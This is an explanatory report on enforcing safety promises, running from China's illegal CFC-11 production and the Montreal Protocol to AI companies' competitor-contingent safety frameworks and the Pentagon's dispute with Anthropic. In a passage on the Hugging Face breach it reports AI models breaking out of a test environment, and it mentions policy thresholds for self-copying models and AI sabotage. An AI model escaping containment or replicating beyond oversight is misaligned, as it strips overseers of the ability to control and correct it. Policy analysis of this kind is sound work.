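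*Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reports that estimated CFC-11 emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in 2014–2018. Researchers calculated these figures from the gas's approximate breakdown rate and from air measurements that NOAA and a separate international network take at 13 remote sites around the world. Old foam and refrigeration equipment still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking.

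NOAA scientists announced the increase in May 2018. Other researchers then used wind data to trace polluted air that reached two monitoring stations in eastern Asia. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that these researchers attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The article calls this the first known substantive violation of the protocol.

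The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* presents evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to make foam. Traders told the campaign group that most of China's foam industry used it because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government responded quickly. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) describes raids on three secret factories, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop. Officials inspected 1,172 companies in late 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. The government also began monitoring production of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Ten refrigerant manufacturers set up a fund that offered informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

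In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent a company's legal representative to prison for ten months, the first such sentence in China. Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case* reports that the company had used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years. *Exec gets prison for banned chemical* (Hou, 2020) reports that it forfeited the 1.4 million yuan it had earned from this and paid a fine of 700,000 yuan. A similar company would gain 1.4 million yuan if it escaped detection and lose 700,000 if it didn't, so using CFC-11 is profitable on average if the chance of detection is below two-thirds. The prison sentence was probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

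Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, a third of their level in 2014–2017. The raids can't explain much of this drop, because officials found only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11. Most producers must have stopped without a recorded raid, perhaps because they now thought officials might find them. Some production may also have continued. NOAA estimates that manufacturers had put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 into products that will leak for years, although the effect on the ozone layer should be small.

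More recent measurements are less reassuring. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still released about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. This suggests that the rules still have gaps, though it doesn't prove that anyone was making CFC-11, because the protocol allows factories to use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material for other chemicals.

Researchers exposed the CFC-11 violation about five years after it began, compared with more than 14 years for the Soviet programme. They could sample air in other countries, so they needed neither a defector nor China's permission. The violators also seem to have been private companies breaking Chinese law, so the Chinese government could enforce the treaty by shutting down some small factories. Gorbachev would have had to confront his own army to end the Soviet programme.

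### AI treaties enforced through chips and markets

Some proposals for AI treaties resemble the Montreal Protocol. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met common standards. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised hardware such as AI chips. A country that stayed out would lose more trade as more countries joined.

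Chips are a promising means of pressure because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. But the threat of withholding chips weakens as an excluded country builds up its own chip industry. In Barrett and Dannenberg's example, suppose trade with each partner is worth *b* instead of 3. When the other four countries have joined, a country gets 10 + 4*b* by joining and 13 by staying out, so it will join only if *b* is above 0.75. Existing export controls also weaken the threat, since a country that already can't buy the best chips won't lose them by refusing to sign. China faces American controls of this kind, so its incentive would have to come from regaining access. Restored access could become part of any deal to coordinate AI development, such as the one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

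The benefits of AI may also be far more concentrated than those of CFCs. A country that kept making CFCs could hope for a larger share of a modest market. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some people believe the first country to develop artificial general intelligence could dominate the world. In the five-country example, the last outsider gets 13 by staying out and would get 22 by joining. If it also expected to gain more than 9 from developing AI alone, it would stay out despite losing all its trade with the others.

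It is unclear whether such a prize exists. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead, and they argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a government that believes in the prize may reject a treaty even if the prize does not exist.

The military value of AI creates a further problem. Governments had no strong security reason to keep making CFCs, but some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undermine that enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this. Even so, governments that take the danger seriously would be reluctant to fall behind or to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, much as the Soviet Union was with biological weapons.

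Verification would be difficult even with their cooperation. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a satellite picture of one doesn't show what kind of model it is training. AI may eventually make monitoring easier, as the paper also notes, but the countries involved would first have to trust the monitoring system.

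Finally, AI has no cheap substitute. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the protocol created a new market for them as it closed the old one. Barrett counts this among the unusually favourable conditions for protecting the ozone layer. A developer that agrees not to build a more powerful model has no comparable product to sell instead. Compensation would also be harder to negotiate. A factory owner can document the cost of switching to another chemical, but rival governments are unlikely to agree on the value of a lost chance to lead the world in AI.

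## AI companies' safety frameworks and what rivals do

AI companies mostly write their safety policies alone and can change them at any time, unlike the governments in the Montreal Protocol, which negotiated their duties together and could not rewrite them individually. By 2026 the largest AI developers had used this freedom to make some of their promises competitor-contingent, meaning that the strength of the promise depends on what rival developers do.

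### If a model becomes dangerous, work stops

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Announcing a later version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original principle as a conditional, or "if-then", commitment. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model had such an ability, the company had to stop work on it until specified safeguards were in place for training or releasing it.

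Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The policy described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because nobody yet knew what safeguards more capable models would need.

An if-then promise is easy to make, since even a company that thinks the danger is remote can agree to act if it appears. The company has to do little to keep the promise until a model crosses the threshold. By then it has spent heavily on the model, rivals may have one like it, and a delay is at its most expensive. The company therefore has much more to gain from breaking the promise than it did when it made it.

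Anthropic's safety policy did fairly well in its first test. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models and built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with weapons. It judged the cost reasonable. Within months of Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Under the 2025 version, models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

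### How Anthropic's policy changed

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several early changes. In October 2024 the company left in place its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also changed the threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

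Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive. Testing every three months had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The danger also comes mainly from large numbers of outside users, so the few employees able to steal a model add little to it. Still, when a company relaxes a standard in the month it takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether new evidence or the deadline prompted the change.

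Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, although a footnote in the October 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. That exception became the basis of the new policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations.

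The two lists differ widely on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for example. Anthropic recommends that every developer of a model able to help create such weapons make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

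### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does. The company says that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is the problem of punished compliance, but Anthropic also claims that the public would be worse off too.

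That claim is plausible but hard to check. It assumes rivals would not slow down in response to a pause, and the race models differ on this. It also assumes that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the competition there. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the stronger promise before compliance had become too burdensome, because it expected that to happen.

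Anthropic gives other reasons too. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Governments have also acted more slowly than the company hoped. Finally, it expected that it might be unable to reach the highest safety levels alone. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

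Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and rightly, because the standards would have been meaningless. Openly weakening the commitment at least lets rivals and governments see which precautions the company doesn't expect to take alone. But the commitment is still weaker, and the change came around the time of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, when the company was under unusual pressure.

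### More disclosure, fewer duties

Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments".

Goals like these can still get work done. One of Anthropic's was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to report weaknesses through its bug bounty programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026. But the goal didn't require Anthropic to hold back a profitable model, so meeting it doesn't show whether the company would meet a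 goal that did.

Several new rules make a breach easier to detect. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, and staff can report violations anonymously. Outside experts must also review any Risk Report that covers a model above the policy's highest threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

But an inspector now has fewer violations to find, because a Risk Report that candidly describes a high level of danger complies with Anthropic's policy. The company may even justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. When this argument plays a major part in a decision, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission. Anthropic must also describe what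 it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. A company that can do this can change its policy instead of breaching it, so even a heavy penalty for breach would not hold it to the original terms. A fixed notice period would help because staff, customers and rivals could object before the change took effect.

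Anthropic has updated the policy four times since February 2026. One update gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. Another reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see complete Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. The others still get a lightly edited version. None of the updates restored the promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

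### Three scenarios involving competitors

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three scenarios that depend on its rivals. The first two involve "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has become twice as fast as its earlier baseline, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

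| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
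| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can | Delay ends when Anthropic catches up; the duty no longer applies if the evidence fails for any one of those competitors |
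| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything | No stated end; it doesn't apply if the safeguard would cost Anthropic more |

The table leaves out the most dangerous situation in the race models, in which a company is level with a rival that has weak safeguards. If Anthropic were in that position, neither of the first two scenarios would apply, because it would not be in the lead and its competitors would not all be careful. It has therefore made no promise to delay in that case. The first scenario also closely resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead and takes none when a rival draws level. An unregulated company in that model behaves this way without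 any promise, so Anthropic's promise makes a difference only if it would otherwise have used its lead to go faster.

The wording also favours going ahead when the evidence is unclear, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it leads or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. The company admits that it will often have to rely on its own judgement, and it would gain from deciding that the evidence falls short. The Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft had a similar conflict of interest.

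The July update made the speed test for highly capable models harder to meet. Anthropic does not count the test as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company argues that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. Even if that is true, AI could do a large share of the research without triggering either promise to delay, so long as it couldn't replace the whole research staff.

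These scenarios are a minimum. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. This statement may influence staff and directors, but an outsider could hardly prove that the company had failed to follow it.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first meet four conditions:

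- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until the company confirms that a rival is careless, whereas in Anthropic's first two scenarios, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has good evidence that it leads or that its rivals are careful. OpenAI's approach therefore gives the public more protection when nobody is sure what competitors are doing, which is probably most of the time. OpenAI must also announce any change to its safeguards under the clause, which gives critics a chance to challenge it.

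The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This is less specific than OpenAI's clause and sets no minimum for the company's safeguards relative to a rival's. The company has so much discretion that it could hardly breach its policy by citing competition.

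Neither company seems to have returned to an unconditional promise since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists both among the developers that have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It also urges Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding".

### How one careless rival can release the rest

In the table of two rival developers, a company that keeps its promise while the other breaks it gets 0. A commitment that depends on what competitors do lets the company respond and get 1 instead. This protection makes it easier to commit in the first place, and a company that would never agree to stop alone may agree to stop if others do.

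The commitment can also deter a breach, as the threat of retaliation did when the two developers met repeatedly. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing, and a company's internal safeguards are hard for a rival to observe.

A threat to relax safeguards in response to a rival's carelessness works only on a rival that would suffer from it. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to care whether Anthropic becomes less careful. The members of the Montreal Protocol chose a better threat, since cutting off trade would have hurt outsiders without harming the ozone layer. An AI developer that relaxes its safeguards endangers the public as well as the rival.

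If a developer's safety promise applies only when it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, the promise is less likely to apply the more rivals there are. Suppose a developer has four rivals, all of them careful, and a 90 per cent chance of finding strong evidence of this for each one. If the chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all four only 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the time. In the other 34 per cent, its promise doesn't apply, even though all four rivals are careful. With eight careful rivals, the promise would apply only 43 per cent of the time. If the developer then relaxes its safeguards, its rivals' promises may lapse too, because one of their competitors really has become less careful.

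OpenAI's conditions limit this process but don't rule it out. OpenAI must stay more protective than the careless rival, but it could still lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it is weaker if every developer applies it separately. Suppose a careless release creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and four other developers would each add 1 percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each might consider its own addition too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk to about 14 per cent.

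A safety commitment that depends on what rivals do would be much stronger if an outside body decided whether rivals met the condition. A developer could no longer escape its commitment by misjudging rivals in its own favour, and its rivals would know in advance what counted as compliance. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Some companies have since brought in embedded evaluators, who have continuing, employee-like access and could supply part of the evidence.

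### The July 2026 review

In July 2026 NPR stations carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which covered a third-party review of AI companies' safety commitments called the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, produced the index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. They relied mostly on public documents, supplemented by a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

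The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions about competitors. The other five companies had committed to less from the start. The review urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks, and found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to model release decisions.

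Those gaps matter for Anthropic's second scenario, which requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If even one of those five companies built such a model under its present policies, Anthropic would lack that evidence, and its duty to match its careful rivals would not apply.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because customers add their own safety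 controls.

The finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades, since anyone can compare the old and new policies. But it is a count of companies, not promises, so it doesn't show what share of their commitments the companies have kept. The institute also had to assume that companies' reports about themselves were true, so a company that published a strict policy and secretly ignored it might have scored better than one that openly relaxed its rules.

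### Delays that companies accepted

Companies have sometimes slowed down to their own disadvantage. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of such flaws, in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and waited until June to release Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

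Holding back a product that customers wanted was probably expensive. However, hacking is not one of the four thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to act cautiously than that the policy can make it do so. Caution was also in the company's interest, because it could have faced lawsuits and a public backlash if criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks.

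OpenAI has also interrupted its work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July on a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Voss's *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August, after researchers rated the model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its hacking abilities. According to Voss, some business customers lost access in the middle of a task.

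If Voss is right about the August pause, that pause is the clearest case of an if-then commitment working as intended, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But Voss's account comes from a small news site and may describe the same interruption as Altman did. Altman's statement is stronger evidence that a pause took place, but any company might stop work after a breach to find out how its models had escaped, whether or not it had promised to.

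On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it was at least six weeks long and that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to work that included alignment, the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

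How much a six-week delay hurts a lab depends on how much a lead helps. In Gan's main scenario, a year's lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize by about 22 percentage points. At that rate, falling six weeks behind would lower a lab's chance by only two or three percentage points. If the prize is enormous, the expected loss is still a lot of money, but it is not enough to put a company out of the race.

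Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to prevent a costly accident or make regulators friendlier, but other news can also move a share price. The rise at least suggests that shareholders don't always punish a safety delay, though it is little evidence of how they would react to one that lasted a year.

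### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls the race to the top, a company shows that responsible practices are possible so that market forces will push others to adopt them. He stresses that the term doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

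This mechanism can change the payoffs in the table of two developers. Suppose that when only one company keeps its promise, staff and customers worth *t* move to it from the other. The company that breaks its promise then gets 5 − *t*, and the one that keeps it gets *t*. Keeping the promise is the better choice if *t* is above 2 when the rival keeps its promise, and if *t* is above 1 when the rival breaks it. A large enough loss of staff and customers can therefore deter a company from breaking its promise, as a fine would, without a regulator. As with a fine, the loss has to grow with the gain from breaking the promise.

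The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports Amodei's argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's, and several governments later required developers to publish similar documents. But companies also made commitments to governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so some might have published frameworks without Anthropic's example.

Critics doubted early on that the frameworks would survive commercial pressure. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not pay for billion-dollar training runs at a company whose safety commitments reduced their returns, so even a company that began with good intentions would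 have to put profit first to stay at the frontier.

The retreat from pause promises fits this prediction better than it fits the race to the top. Yet the companies kept parts of their frameworks, continued testing and publishing, and in some areas disclosed more than before. Amodei's mechanism may work well for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply, but do little to make companies keep a promise to stop work on a valuable model. Anthropic's third scenario makes a similar distinction. It requires the company to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if the cost is comparable, and it doesn't require a delay.

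In *darios weird race to the top* (2026), the AI researcher David Bau writes that he had long believed in Anthropic and its staff, but found it "convenient" that its plan for making AI safe required it to build the most powerful AI first. He also recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous to release, which looked like theatre to him because OpenAI had nothing at stake. By that standard, restricting Mythos was a more serious act, because Anthropic risked disappointing paying customers.

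Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. The Mythos restrictions and the training delay are evidence for the first claim. The second is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other companies would have worked without Anthropic. Amodei also has a stake in the answer, and his account of what recruits told rival companies is difficult for outsiders to verify.

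The training delay is a better test than most because Amodei wants other developers to slow down too. If they hold back their own models without a law or an agreement, his mechanism will have worked on a commitment that delays their work. If they use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic's lead will shrink, and so will its duty to wait under the first scenario in its own policy.

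## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Amodei's race to the top depends on customers who prefer careful suppliers. In early 2026 one of Anthropic's most powerful customers, the US Department of Defense, told the company to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the government stopped buying from it and tried to cut it off from other customers.

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

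### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had only the contract, not technical controls, to enforce these limits, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

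In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's reasons. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Amodei argues that today's AI is too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. He also objects that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only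 lawfully would not have prevented this.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

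### The lost contract and the wider penalty

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon invoked two supply chain laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

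The government's measures differed widely in how far they reached:

| Measure | What it did | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing Claude at the Pentagon | Ended the Pentagon's own purchases | Lawful; Anthropic did not contest the right to choose a supplier |
| Trump's order | Ended use by all federal agencies | Judge Lin ruled in August that it violated the Constitution |
| Hegseth's ban | Stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
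| Designation under a 2010 law | Kept Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 law | Barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it | An appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Only the first of these is a buyer's ordinary right, and the Pentagon could have stopped there. It used a rarely invoked statute instead of ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out. Before the designation, a senior official told Axios that the administration would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Scientific American.

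More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company suing the government has reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against the figures. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, which prevented most of the loss.

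The threat alone was still a strong incentive. If "multiple billions" means $2 billion, subtracting the $200 million agreement leaves $1.8 billion in other lost business. If a company in Anthropic's position saw only a one-in-nine chance that the wider penalty would survive in court, its expected loss from that penalty would be another $200 million. A penalty that is probably illegal can therefore double the expected cost of keeping a safety limit.

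Competition allowed the Pentagon to punish Anthropic for keeping its safety commitments. If every capable developer had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or do without the best models. Hegseth could threaten to replace Anthropic because he expected other developers to agree to his terms.

### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and added that OpenAI itself had later described the announcement as confusing.

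Lin's order does not give the terms of that agreement. Hegseth's January instruction suggests that OpenAI had to accept any lawful use, but a supplier can sign such a clause and still train its models to refuse certain tasks. It is therefore unclear how much OpenAI gave up to get the work, or whether its safeguards achieve some of what Anthropic wanted. Rivals could still see that Anthropic had refused and lost a customer, and that OpenAI had a deal the same day.

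The Pentagon also moved quickly to replace Claude. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument is that elected authorities should decide what the armed forces may do. Congress makes the laws, and the president commands the military. If suppliers could add their own restrictions, executives would be making defence policy without answering to voters. Thayer (2026) makes a related point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

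Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, relying on such a call would be a serious defect in a weapons system. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

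The government also feared that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to refuse military tasks. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. No test can cover every situation that Claude, or any replacement, might encounter in a war. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models; the difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

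Anthropic replied that it had never sought a say in military operations. Its limits covered two broad kinds of use, and the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The company also showed that the Pentagon tested each new model before deploying it, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation.

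The argument about elected authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms. It may also justify keeping Claude out of systems that the Pentagon buys from other companies, since Anthropic's limits would otherwise still affect the Pentagon through its contractors. It does not justify Hegseth's ban, which would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department.

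### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the company had been entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

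The designation also failed under the 2010 law. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also required Hegseth to explain which milder measures he had considered, and he never did. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment from its senior intelligence official, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

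Lin thought the official reasons were a pretext. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly already using it.

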